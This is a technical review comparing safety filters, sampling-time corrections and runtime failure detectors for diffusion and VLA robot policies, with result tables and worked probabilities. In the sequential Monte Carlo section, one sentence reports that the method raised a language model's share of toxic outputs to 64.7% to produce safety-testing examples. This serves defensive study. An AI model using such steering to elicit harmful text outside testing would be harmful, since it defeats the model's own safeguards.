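A filter that pushes the arm sideways to prevent a collision can still cause the task to fail. The push can move the arm to positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy may act poorly and its errors may compound. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that diffusion policies are particularly prone to such compounding errors. Their path-consistent safety filter (PACS) changes only the robot's speed along the path the policy generated.

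PACS first turns an action chunk into a smooth trajectory that passes through all its waypoints and stays within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. At each safety step, it takes a short piece of this trajectory followed by a full stop on the same path, and calculates every place that the robot and nearby moving objects could occupy in that time. The robot continues only if the result satisfies the safety rule. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check, so it always has a verified way to stop.

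If no contact is acceptable, the rule requires the robot to be stationary by the time anyone could touch it. For tasks that involve contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the rule limits the robot's kinetic energy instead. The guarantee covers the physical robot, assuming that measurement errors, tracking errors, and the speed and acceleration of people and objects stay within known bounds.

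Slowing the robot down could itself cause errors in a policy trained only on fast movements. Römer and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs are much the same whether the robot moves slowly or quickly.

They ran each task 30 times on a real Franka arm. The table gives percentages:

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in an unsafe state without filter |
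|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion policy | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 | 32 |
| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77 | 80 | 41 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63 | 63 | 85 |

Every run without the PACS filter broke the safety rule at some point, and no run with it did. The feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and a separate demonstration used a real person.

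On the sorting task, a barrier-function filter succeeded in only 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. In recorded paths, the barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover. In three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table, the barrier filter succeeded in 4% of runs on average and the two versions of PACS in 69% and 72%. The same trajectory planner without safety stops succeeded in 70%, so braking had almost no effect on the success rate. The original controller had reached 91%. The largest drop was on Square, and Römer and colleagues attribute most of it to inaccuracies in converting hand movements to joint movements.

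PACS works best when the obstacle moves away by itself, as a person's hand does. Römer and colleagues designed it for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. In the obstacle example, a robot heading for −1 would stop in front of the box and stay there until the policy sampled a path on the right.

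## Redrawing, choosing among samples and stopping

A robot that has stopped in front of the box can continue only when the policy samples the path on the right. With rejection sampling, the software searches for that path before the robot moves. It draws an action chunk, checks it against the constraint, and draws again with fresh noise until a chunk passes.

### Why rejection keeps the policy's proportions

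Let C be the safe set and q the probability that a single draw lies in it. For any set of actions B, the accepted action lies in B with a probability that sums over the number k of rejected draws before it:

P(accepted action in B) = Σ (1 − q)ᵏ · π(B ∩ C) = π(B ∩ C) / q

Redrawing until an action passes the check samples from the policy's own distribution with the unsafe actions removed and the rest rescaled, the target Bhattacharya and colleagues set for safe sampling. If the check rejects both the box and the shelf, every accepted action in the obstacle example is +1. The method doesn't need a gradient or the nearest safe point. It checks only finished actions, so it never evaluates the average of two modes.

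Rejection can only select from what the policy produces. If the policy has lost the mode at +1, redrawing will not recover it. A policy that runs with fixed noise returns the same action every time.

### The cost of redrawing

If each draw is safe with probability q, it takes 1/q draws on average to get a safe one. With the box in place, q is 0.44, so the average is 2.3 draws. The chance of finding a safe action within n draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 16 draws, all of them are unsafe in about one in 11,000 decisions.

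When safe actions are rare, the number of draws needed rises quickly. At q = 0.001, finding a safe action takes 1,000 draws on average, and a limit of 100 draws is enough only 9.5% of the time. A 99% chance of finding one takes about 4,600 draws.

Drawing samples in parallel saves time. Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, measured 77 milliseconds to generate one trajectory from a diffusion policy and 90 milliseconds to generate 100 together. At 90 milliseconds per 100, generating 4,600 would still take about four seconds.

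Bhattacharya and colleagues tested rejection on their simulated shelf task with a limit of 100 draws. Rejection lowered the collision rate from 80.0% to 38.7%, but used 8,745 network calls per run, compared with 240 for ordinary sampling. Since a correct check never accepts a collision, the remaining collisions probably came from decisions where the robot reached the limit and moved anyway.

A developer has to decide in advance what the robot does if no draw passes the safety check. Executing the last draw gives up the safety guarantee, and projecting it onto the safe set may produce an implausible action. The robot can also carry out a failsafe trajectory, such as the verified stop in the PACS filter of Römer and colleagues. The software has to check that such a trajectory will still exist after the proposed chunk, because a safe chunk can still lead the robot to a state with no safe way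 out.

### Errors in the safety check

Redrawing after a rejection raises the chance of executing an unsafe action that the check misses. Suppose the check detects the box but does not cover the shelf. One draw in 100 goes to the shelf, but only 45 in 100 pass the check, so the shelf accounts for 2.2% of accepted actions, up from 1% of all draws.

The effect is much larger when safe actions are rare. If the check accepts every safe action and wrongly accepts a fraction m of unsafe ones, the share of accepted actions that are unsafe is

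m(1 − q) / (m(1 − q) + q)

Suppose a check catches 99% of unsafe actions (m = 0.01) and passes every safe one, and the sampler redraws until an action passes. The accepted action is unsafe 1.3% of the time if 44% of samples are safe (q = 0.44), but 91% of the time if only 0.1% are safe (q = 0.001). The check is almost useless in the second case because the sampler usually draws an unsafe action that the check misses before it draws a safe one.

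### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection completes every sample before checking it. Sequential Monte Carlo instead stops spending computation on poor samples early. It runs a population of partly denoised samples, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Advance each particle by one sampling step.
2. Give it a weight that reflects how promising it looks.
3. Draw a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising particles are copied and poor ones disappear.

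In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) choose the weights so that their product along a particle's whole path equals exp(−βL(a)), where L is the cost of the finished action. The target is then π(a) exp(−βL(a)), as in gradient guidance, but L does not have to be differentiable.

How much the method gains depends on the early weights. In *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) first consider giving every particle the same weight until the end. The number of particles needed then grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the original distribution. For a hard constraint this divergence is log(1/q), so the method again needs about 1/q particles, which is no improvement.

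At the other extreme, the ideal weighting function is the probability that a partial sample will end up satisfying the condition. A sampler that used it to choose every step would need only one particle. This probability is intractable to compute, so Wu and colleagues instead evaluate the condition on the averaged estimate of the finished sample, the same estimate that causes errors in gradient guidance. The weights correct for the error this introduces, and under regularity conditions the result becomes exact as the number of particles grows without limit, but there is no such guarantee with only a few particles.

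In the obstacle example, every particle starts with the estimate −0.08, which is inside the obstacle. Giving collisions a weight of zero would delete the whole population at the first step. A soft penalty would give all the particles the same weight, so it would have no effect until they move towards different modes and their weights begin to differ.

Adding fresh random noise at each step determines whether the method can reach rare actions. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) describes versions for flow models with and without this noise. Without it, copies of a particle stay identical, so the final actions can only be ones that the initial noise vectors already led to. Adding noise at each step lets the copies separate, so the population can approach a rare outcome in stages. For example, if half of the particles survive each of ten rounds, the survivors represent an outcome with a probability of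 about one in 1,000.

Singhal and colleagues demonstrated this on text, to generate examples for safety testing. With eight particles, their method raised a diffusion language model's share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. Eight independent draws would include a toxic output only 2.4% of the time. A robot's safe actions might be equally rare, but the method would work as well for them only if early estimates predicted safety as well as they predicted toxicity. Bhattacharya and colleagues also note that the number of particles must grow as the safe set shrinks. All the particles can still end up unsafe, so the finished action needs the same check as in rejection.

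### Choosing the densest sample

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo both need a stated constraint or cost function. Without one, the software can draw many samples and rank them by how typical they are. The trajectory-variance filter scores each sample by its denoising history, whereas KDPE, the method of Rosasco and colleagues, compares samples with each other.

KDPE draws 100 trajectories for the same observation and takes the eighth action from each, the last one that the robot will execute before the next call. It then estimates the density at each of these actions:

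ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ k(a, aᵢ)

Here k is a Gaussian kernel whose value falls as two actions differ more in hand position, hand rotation or gripper opening. The robot executes the trajectory with the highest density.

On ten simulated datasets covering seven tasks, KDPE raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% with one network design and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Gains were larger on tasks that need precision and on data from less skilled operators. On a real arm, success rose from 45 to 48 of 50 runs at picking up a soft toy, from 41 to 44 of 100 at sorting cubes, and from 6 to 7 of 10 at making coffee. The real-arm differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

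Choosing the least dense trajectory instead gives clearer evidence that outliers do harm. With the first network, average success fell to 71.6%, and success on Tool-Hang fell to 7%. Ordinary sampling reached 59% on Tool-Hang even after the experimenters had changed an object's colour.

In the original obstacle example, KDPE would almost never choose the shelf, because the single trip to +3 has few neighbours. It would discard most samples that fall between modes for the same reason.

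### When the typical action is the unsafe one

When most samples make the same mistake, density ranking makes that mistake more likely. After the box arrives, 55% of draws still go to −1 and hit it. KDPE would choose the larger group among its 100 draws, which would be the group at −1 about 87% of the time. Random sampling picks the open side in 44% of draws. Bhattacharya and colleagues introduce their sampler with an example that has the same structure, in which a policy has three ways of reaching an apple and the most likely one passes through an obstacle.

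A failure can also be the densest action when most draws are good. Suppose 70% of draws are good but split equally among four strategies, while the other 30% all contain the same mistake. Each good strategy has 17.5% of the draws, so the mistake forms the largest group. A bad movement that varies little from draw to draw can also have a higher density than a more common good one that varies more.

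Rosasco and colleagues recognise a related limitation, that a rare trajectory may be the one that brings the robot back from an unfamiliar state. They suggest detecting such states and switching to a different selection rule. If a constraint is known, it is safer to discard the trajectories that violate it before ranking the rest.

### Selected diffusion noise

Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise*, describe a VLA's output as a mixture of good and failing behaviour:

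π = (1 − ε) · p_good + ε · p_fail

The share ε depends on the situation. According to the SDN paper, failures "need not be random outliers" and can have substantial probability, so SDN does not rely on density alone. It also looks for actions that depend on the object the robot is supposed to handle. One failure it targets occurs when a robot misses a carrot but continues to the plate with an empty gripper.

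At each decision, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 12 action chunks from the real camera image.
2. Hide the target object in the image and draw another 12.
3. For each chunk in the first group, compute its average distance d_good to its nearest neighbours in that group and d_bad to its nearest neighbours in the second.
4. Keep the three or five chunks with the highest d_bad − d_good.
5. Execute the smoothest of these, measured by the size of a_{t+3} − 3a_{t+2} + 3a_{t+1} − a_t, which approximates jerk.

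A chunk's score is d_bad minus d_good, so a chunk with d_good = 0.2 and d_bad = 0.9 scores 0.7. A chunk with d_good = 0.1 and d_bad = 0.3 scores only 0.2, although it lies in a denser part of the first group. Its d_bad is low because the policy produces similar movements when it cannot detect the target.

Across nine simulated tasks, SDN raised average success from 63.9% to 72.6% with π0 and from 49.5% to 54.5% with GR00T N1.6. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised the average from 30% to 48.3%. Choosing by smoothness alone reached 46.7%, and choosing by dependence on the target alone reached 43.3%. The paper gives 20 runs per task, but 20 runs cannot produce some of its percentages, such as 53.33%, so the precision of the real-robot results is unclear.

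Neither criterion measures collisions, so a smooth movement towards the target can score well even if it hits a new box. A detour around the box might score badly, because the policy could make the same detour with the target hidden. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that hiding objects may not expose failures with other causes, such as changes in lighting.

### Signals for stopping the robot

If no sample is trustworthy, choosing the best one does not help. A failure detector computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so the robot can stop or ask for help. Disagreement between valid modes is a common cause of false alarms. In the obstacle example, samples at −1 and +1 are far apart, although both are safe.

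**FIPER** (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, 2025) combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and its error grows on observations unlike those. The second measures how widely the actions in many sampled chunks are scattered. For each future time step, the method sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes the entropy of their distribution across the bins.

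Entropy does not depend on the distance between modes. With bins 0.2 wide, the three narrow peaks of the obstacle example have an entropy of 0.74 and a variance of 1.07. Actions spread evenly from −1 to +1 have a higher entropy, 2.30, but a variance of only 0.33, so a detector based on variance would wrongly flag the three peaks instead of the even spread. Entropy still rises with the number of modes, and 16 equally likely narrow modes would score 2.77. FIPER reduces the resulting false alarms by requiring both of its scores to be high over a window of recent decisions, so a familiar junction with several valid routes should not trigger it.

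FAIL-Detect's best score avoids the problem because it doesn't use the actions. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a flow model to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score for a new observation is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which is large if the observation is unusual.

**ActProbe** (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the action chunks that the robot is about to execute. It computes two signals, the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the old and new chunks and the vector norm of the new chunk. A network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the history of both signals. Unlike the other two detectors, ActProbe trains on labelled successes and failures.

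A harmless change from the left route to the right makes ActProbe's first signal jump. The network can learn from its training data that one jump is normal and repeated jumps are not. But the alarm depends on the highest probability the network has predicted so far, and a single wrong prediction is enough to trigger it. Real-time chunking would weaken the first signal, because it forces overlapping chunks to be consistent.

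A score can warn of a rare dangerous draw before the robot acts only if it depends on the action drawn. In the obstacle example, the observation and the distribution of possible actions are the same before a trip to the shelf as before a safe pass. FAIL-Detect's observation score and both of FIPER's scores would therefore be about the same in either case, and could rise only after the robot had started to go wrong. ActProbe's second signal would be 3 instead of 1 as soon as the policy drew the action that leads to the shelf. But it would miss a dangerous action of ordinary size, such as −1 with the box in place.

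### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

All three detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a way of using past scores to limit errors on new data. ActProbe has the simplest version. Run the robot until there are n new successful runs, record the highest score in each, and sort these scores. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

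where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 46th lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions among the old and new scores. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five positions, which happens in at most 5/51, or 9.8%, of cases.

FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes during the run, because a score that is normal in the middle of a task may be a warning sign at the start. The threshold at each moment is the average score plus a calibrated margin, and a successful run should stay below it throughout with probability at least 1 − α. FIPER offers a similar changing threshold and two alternatives.

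The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues explain that a guarantee about failures would require examples of failures, which they avoid collecting.

The guarantee also requires enough runs from the right conditions. With ten calibration runs, the simple rule cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. FIPER used only ten runs for each real-robot task, although its test results were averaged over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and set the threshold. This strictly breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they report that it worked well.

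When conditions change, the false-alarm rate can far exceed its target. Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on ordinary scenes and tested it on a real robot with a towel that was crumpled or a new colour. With most of the scores they tried, the detector flagged many successful runs as failures, sometimes nearly all. Calibrating on successful runs from the new scene helps, but it requires collecting those runs first.

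### Measured accuracy

FIPER's average balanced accuracy over three simulated and two real tasks was 78%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag, so random guessing would score 50%. Results ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Used alone, the entropy score reached 74% and the unfamiliarity score 67%.

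The choice of threshold and alarm rule matters more than the average suggests:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Calibrated curve | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | One constant value | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each time | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Calibrated curve | 98% | 82% |
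| Either score is high | One constant value | 93% | 57% |
| Either score is high | Separate quantile at each time | 100% | 95% |

The separate quantiles, the only type of threshold that the theorem does not cover, gave the best early detection. The covered types still gave more false alarms than the targets of 1% to 10%, probably because the tests included changed scenes. If 5% of runs fail, a detector with the figures in the third row raises an alarm in 38% of runs, and about one in eight of those alarms is real.

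Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracies of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots for FAIL-Detect. These figures average the best-performing score in each case, so a developer who must choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The observation score was the most consistent and took about 0.04 seconds per decision. STAC, an older detector, took 1.45 seconds because it compares 256 sampled chunks with those from the previous decision. STAC also tends to react when the policy settles on one of several valid modes, because the distribution of actions then changes abruptly.

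Huang and colleagues measured how often ActProbe scores a failed run higher than a successful one, using only the first quarter of each run. The average was 75.8% across nine tests with four VLAs, compared with about 71% for the strongest alternative. They then tested a simulation-trained detector on a real humanoid robot with two new picking tasks. It was correct in 11 of 24 runs, while two other detectors were correct in 5 and 1. The better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been correct in at least 12.

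All of these tests count failed tasks, and many such failures develop slowly. FIPER's correct alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum run length. A collision within a single chunk may happen before the next score is available, so a detector cannot replace checking each chunk before the robot executes it.

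## Head-to-head tests of guidance, projection and rejection

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested guidance, projection and rejection on the same unmodified policies. They also tested CS-Pi, their own sampler, which combines projection with redrawing.

### How CS-Pi works

CS-Pi uses the projected action as the starting point for another draw instead of executing it:

1. Draw an action â from the policy.
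2. Find the nearest safe action P(â) and the distance to it, δ = ‖â − P(â)‖.
3. If δ is below a small tolerance, execute â.
4. Otherwise, mix the projected action with fresh Gaussian noise z to get x = n·P(â) + (1 − n)·z, where n = k/(k + δ).
5. Run the unmodified policy on x from time t = n instead of t = 0, and return to step 2 with the new action.

The developer chooses the constant k and a maximum number of rounds, which was five on most tasks. If no round produces a safe draw, CS-Pi can project the last draw and execute the result.

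The share of noise, 1 − n, grows with the distance the projection moved the action. With k = 1, it is 9% for a distance of 0.1 and 50% for a distance of 1. The method becomes rejection as k approaches zero, because n also approaches zero and x becomes pure noise. It becomes projection as k grows without limit, because n approaches 1, which makes x the projected action and leaves the policy no sampling time to change it.

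For values of k in between, Bhattacharya and colleagues derive the density of the next action, up to a constant factor:

π(a) · exp(−‖a − c‖² / 2σ²), where σ = δ/k and c = P(â) + σz

The next draw therefore favours actions that are likely under the policy and close to the projection. A larger δ widens the Gaussian, which makes modes farther from the projection more likely to be sampled. The formula assumes that the policy samples exactly from its distribution given x, which a deterministic flow may not do. It also covers only one round, and the paper does not prove that repeated rounds converge.

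In the obstacle example with the box in place, projection moves a draw from −1 to −1.5, so δ is 0.5. With a perfect network and k = 0.5, the next draw reaches the right-hand side only 6% of the time, and the method succeeds within five rounds 26% of the time. With k = 0.1, these figures are 34% and 87%. Five ordinary redraws succeed 95% of the time, so rejection is better here. CS-Pi is more useful when fresh draws are rarely safe but the projected action is close to one the policy would produce.

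A small diagnostic test confirmed that CS-Pi can switch modes. The policy had two equally likely modes in a plane, and an obstacle covered one. Of 241 draws that landed in the covered mode, CS-Pi moved 85.9% to the other. Rejection moved 92.5% with about the same computation. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher moved none with their reported settings, although all the actions they returned were safe.

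### Navigation and sphere avoidance

In the 2D avoidance test, a point robot crossed a square. Its policy generated chunks of 16 velocities and replanned after every four. The experimenters kept the six obstacles from the demonstrations and added new ones that blocked some of the demonstrated routes. They ran each method 200 times in each of six scenarios.

In the sphere test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to move between two sets of joint angles without touching 10 or 16 spheres. The test included eight samples for each task with a safe goal position, of which there were 104 with 10 spheres and 32 with 16. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task without a collision, along with the results from a real arm:

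| Method | 2D avoidance | 10 spheres | 16 spheres | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.2 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2 | 23.6 | 4.7 | 25 |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 20 |
| Rejection | 79.4 | 56.7 | 14.1 | not tested |
| Projection | 99.8 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 40 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0 | 36.4 | 7.4 | not tested |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2 | 61.8 | 21.9 | not tested |
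| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 99.9 | 91.8 | 55 |

In 2D, CS-Pi, SafeDiffuser and projection were all almost perfectly safe. CS-Pi stayed entirely within the area covered by the demonstrations in 86% of runs, SafeDiffuser in 83% and projection in 64%. SafeDiffuser's results on this task contradict the paper's claim that only CS-Pi was both safe and plausible wherever the constraint allowed it. SafeDiffuser also used only a third as many network calls as CS-Pi, which used 283 per run. Rejection used about 74,000.

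With 16 spheres, CS-Pi needed its final projection in 47% of tasks. Without that step, its success rate was 69.9%, only 8 points above ordinary projection. The loop still helped, because projecting its last draw worked much better than projecting the first.

### The shelf task

The shelf test is closer to practical manipulation. A simulated arm had to take a 4 cm cube from a shelf and put it on a table, with new obstacles near the cube or in the arm's path. Each method attempted 150 tasks, 30 in each of five scenarios. In the table, log-likelihood measures how plausible the actions are under the policy, averaged per dimension of the action chunk:

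| Method | Safe success | Collisions | Reached goal | Network calls per run | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 240 | 15.02 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 0.7% | 32.0% | 240 | 10.42 |
| Trust Sampling | 53.3% | 12.0% | 60.7% | 1,104 | 12.23 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 38.7% | 68.0% | 8,745 | 14.22 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 58.7% | 240 | 11.41 |
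| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 19.3% | 16.7% | 240 | 7.50 (median) |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 44.7% | 8.0% | 48.7% | 432 | 10.90 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 84.7% | 271 | 17.96 |

Guidance and rejection had similar safe success rates but failed in different ways. Guidance collided only once in 150 runs, but it usually pushed the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. Rejection kept the arm on plausible paths, but often ran out of draws before finding a safe one. CS-Pi collided five times, so a developer who cared only about collisions would have no reason to prefer it to guidance here.

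By median log-likelihood, CS-Pi's actions were about as plausible as the uncorrected policy's (9.68 versus 10.00), while projection's were less plausible (8.45). CS-Pi's mean log-likelihood was higher than the policy's, but a few chunks have a large effect on the mean.

CS-Pi probably succeeded on the shelf by repairing projected chunks and seldom switched between modes. With k = 50 and an average first-round distance of 0.287, n is 0.994, so CS-Pi added less than 1% noise. The policy then had to run only briefly to smooth the projected movement, which explains the small increase in network calls. However, the call count excludes the time spent calculating projections. A run took 76 seconds with CS-Pi, 49 with projection and 22 with guidance.

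The headline figure of 81.3% is also somewhat high. Four more evaluations with the same settings gave between 70.7% and 78.7%, averaging 75.8%. That is still 20 points above the success rate of projection, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 63%. CS-Pi used its final projection in 14.7% of planning steps, and its success rate without the final projection was 74.0%.

The choice of k matters too. With k = 1, the distance to the safe set barely fell over five rounds, and the success rate on the shelf was 66.7%. In the narrowest 2D scenario, running up to 20 rounds with a high k reduced the success rate to almost zero unless the software stopped when progress stalled.

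### Why SafeDiffuser worked in 2D but not on the shelf

SafeDiffuser completed every 2D run safely, but only 13.3% of the shelf runs. Collisions explain only part of the difference, because its corrections also usually kept the policy from reaching the goal. On the shelf, the policy reached the goal in 16.7% of runs with the corrections, compared with 75.3% without them.

A point robot can recover from a correction relatively easily because many routes still lead to the goal once it has cleared an obstacle, and it plans again after four steps. The arm has to coordinate seven joints, pass between obstacles and grasp a small cube, so a correction that clears an obstacle can easily make the arm miss the cube.

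SafeDiffuser also corrects the plan at every denoising step. Yang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, because the robot never executes the intermediate plans, and that repeated corrections distort the final one. The shelf results support this explanation, since some of SafeDiffuser's chunks were so improbable under the policy that the mean log-likelihood was meaningless.

SafeFlowMatcher, which generates a complete plan before correcting it, did better on the shelf task but worse in 2D, where it never succeeded in the two narrowest scenarios. It also did better in the maze tests by Yang and colleagues, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the task and perhaps on tuning. Barrier corrections can disrupt manipulation even when they don't change the sampling, as happened with the filter that Römer and colleagues tested on a real arm.

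### An orientation preference

The reaching task with a downward-facing gripper has a preference instead of a safe set. With no safe set to project onto, CS-Pi chooses the action a′ that minimises

L(a′) + ‖a′ − â‖² / 2β

where L is the cost of a bad orientation and β sets how far the action may move. It then adds noise and runs the policy as before.

CS-Pi met both the position and orientation targets in 65.6% of 90 runs, and it met the position target as often as the uncorrected policy did. The best guidance setting met both targets in 6.7%. But Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test the minimisation step without the redrawing loop, so the result does not show how much the loop contributed. They also left out rejection because there was no safe set, although they could have drawn many actions and kept the one with the lowest cost. CS-Pi's joint movements were much less smooth, with peak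 accelerations about 14 times the uncorrected policy's.

### The real arm

The team used π0.5, fine-tuned on a large set of robot demonstrations, to control a physical Franka arm as it put an apple on a plate. Cameras located the obstacles once at the start of each run, and the software represented them as boxes. The team tested each method ten times in each of two layouts.

CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials (95% confidence interval 34% to 74%) and projection in 8 (22% to 61%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between 55% and 40% would take about 170 trials per method. The evidence that CS-Pi beats no correction is much stronger, because the uncorrected policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials.

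In 73.9% of logged chunks, the first draw was already safe and the robot executed it unchanged. CS-Pi's loop found a safe draw in another 21.2%. In the remaining 4.8%, CS-Pi used its final projection, which happened at least once in 15 of the 20 trials.

That final step did not guarantee safety on the real arm. An exact projection would have put the chunk in the safe set, but the approximate solver typically left the planned movement about 1 cm inside an obstacle. The arm also lagged about 5 cm behind its commands, so even a safe plan could end in contact. When a chunk needed the final projection, its actions were less plausible than those from ordinary projection.

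### Where other studies agree and disagree

*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) compares selection, projection and guidance with the method it introduces, INSPO. INSPO uses gradient descent to search for initial noise that leads to a safe action. It relies on a policy that turns noise into an action in a single step, so the search is fast enough to run while the robot moves.

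They added obstacles to three simulated benchmarks and ran each method 50 times on each. On Can, the robot also had to keep the can upright. The selection method drew 32 chunks and executed the one with the lowest cost, even if it was unsafe. The table gives percentages for policies that could not see the obstacles in their camera images or received no images. Any run with a violation counts as a failure or scores zero:

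| Method | Push-T score | Push-T violations | Can success | Can violations | LIBERO-Spatial success | LIBERO-Spatial violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, no correction | 15.1 | 76 | 6 | 94 | 8 | 92 |
| Best of 32 draws | 28.8 | 54 | 12 | 86 | 6 | 94 |
| Projection | 46.6 | 28 | 90 | 8 | 60 | 14 |
| Guidance, 10 steps | 64.3 | 6 | 60 | 38 | 60 | 18 |
| Guidance, 100 steps | 65.7 | 2 | 90 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
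| INSPO, 32 noise vectors | 69.3 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 82 | 2 |

As in the shelf test, drawing more samples helped little when the obstacle lay across the policy's usual path. Guidance beat projection on Push-T, the reverse of the result in every CS-Pi test with a safe set. Chen and colleagues say this is because projection left the planned positions on the edge of the obstacles, so small tracking errors caused collisions. Projection also disturbed the precise contact needed to push the block.

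The comparison is not completely fair, because guidance used a multi-step policy while selection and projection used the one-step policy. On Push-T without obstacles, the multi-step policy scored 92.3 and the one-step policy 81.0, so guidance started with a stronger policy. On a real arm, INSPO succeeded in eight of ten trials and selection in four, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The team left out projection because its calculations often exceeded the time limit.

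*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) reports better results for selection. In its simulation, a delivery robot had to avoid high steps and, where possible, lawns. Each method was run three times on 60 routes. Choosing among 16 paths from the policy raised the average number of completed routes from 44.3 to 48.0 and reduced the distance driven on lawns from 9.2 to 7.0 metres per route. Gradient steering with a weighted sum of penalties for high steps and lawns did only slightly better, with 50 to 51 completed routes and 6.3 to 6.8 metres on lawns per route.

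Jia and How's own method, which gives avoiding steps strict priority over avoiding lawns, completed 56.0 routes with 2.6 metres on lawns, but its routes were about 10 metres longer. In this test, they applied the gradient to finished paths, which avoided the errors guidance makes when it evaluates an average of several modes. On LIBERO, selection alone raised π0's success from 72% to 79%, close to the full method's 81%. But it hardly changed how far the robot carried objects through areas it was supposed to avoid.

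Projection can also leave success nearly unchanged when the safe set is simple. In *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026), projecting actions onto joint position limits changed π0.5's average success only from 75.25% to 74.75%. The same constraint reduced the success of Fast-WAM, another pretrained robot policy, from 83.25% to 76.25%. How much projection lowers success therefore depends on the policy as well as the constraint.

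Penalties can reduce violations almost as much as projection does, in much less time. In the smaller of two mazes, Zhang and colleagues found that projection at every step reduced the total violation from 7.3 to zero, while an augmented Lagrangian penalty method reduced it to 0.002 in about a sixth of the time. These figures are for violations in the plans. In some of their tests with simulated robots, the penalty method was also safer than projection during execution.

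Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the competing methods, who had more reason to tune their own method carefully. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tuned the other methods, but they tested several settings for each on the same benchmarks and reported the best. An independent comparison with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

### New obstacles and rare unsafe modes

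Most of these tests measure how well a correction handles an obstacle that blocks the policy's usual route. The sphere test is an exception because its demonstrations included both layouts, but unsafe draws were still common. None measures how well a correction removes an unsafe mode that the policy rarely samples.

The ranking could be very different for rare modes. In the original obstacle example, 1% of draws go to the shelf. If the check covers the shelf, rejection needs an average of 1.01 draws and preserves the proportions of the two safe modes. CS-Pi would also return the first draw unchanged 99% of the time. Projection would move a draw at +3 only to the edge of the unsafe region, where nobody demonstrated an action. Guidance could also change some safe draws, because it acts before the sampler has settled on a mode.

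Comparing the methods on rare modes would take many more samples. If one draw in 10,000 were unsafe, a test with 3,000 draws would have only a 26% chance of including at least one unsafe draw.

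## Estimating how often a policy will sample an unsafe action

The measured rate of unsafe outcomes depends on what changes between trials. A tester can change the scene, the policy's random draws, or both.

### Separating the scene from the draw

Let p(s) be the probability that actions sampled from the policy lead to an unsafe outcome in scene s. The overall rate μ is the average of p(s) over the scenes in which the robot will work. Running the policy once in each scene gives an estimate of μ but does not show how much p(s) varies across scenes.

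Suppose policy A has a 1% chance of failing in every scene, while policy B always fails in one scene out of 100 and never in the others. Both have μ = 0.01, and with one run per scene their test results would look the same. But redrawing an unsafe action would nearly always produce a safe one under policy A and never under policy B.

To separate the two cases, the tester can run every scene twice with fresh noise:

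P(both runs unsafe) = E[p(s)²] = μ² + Var p(s)

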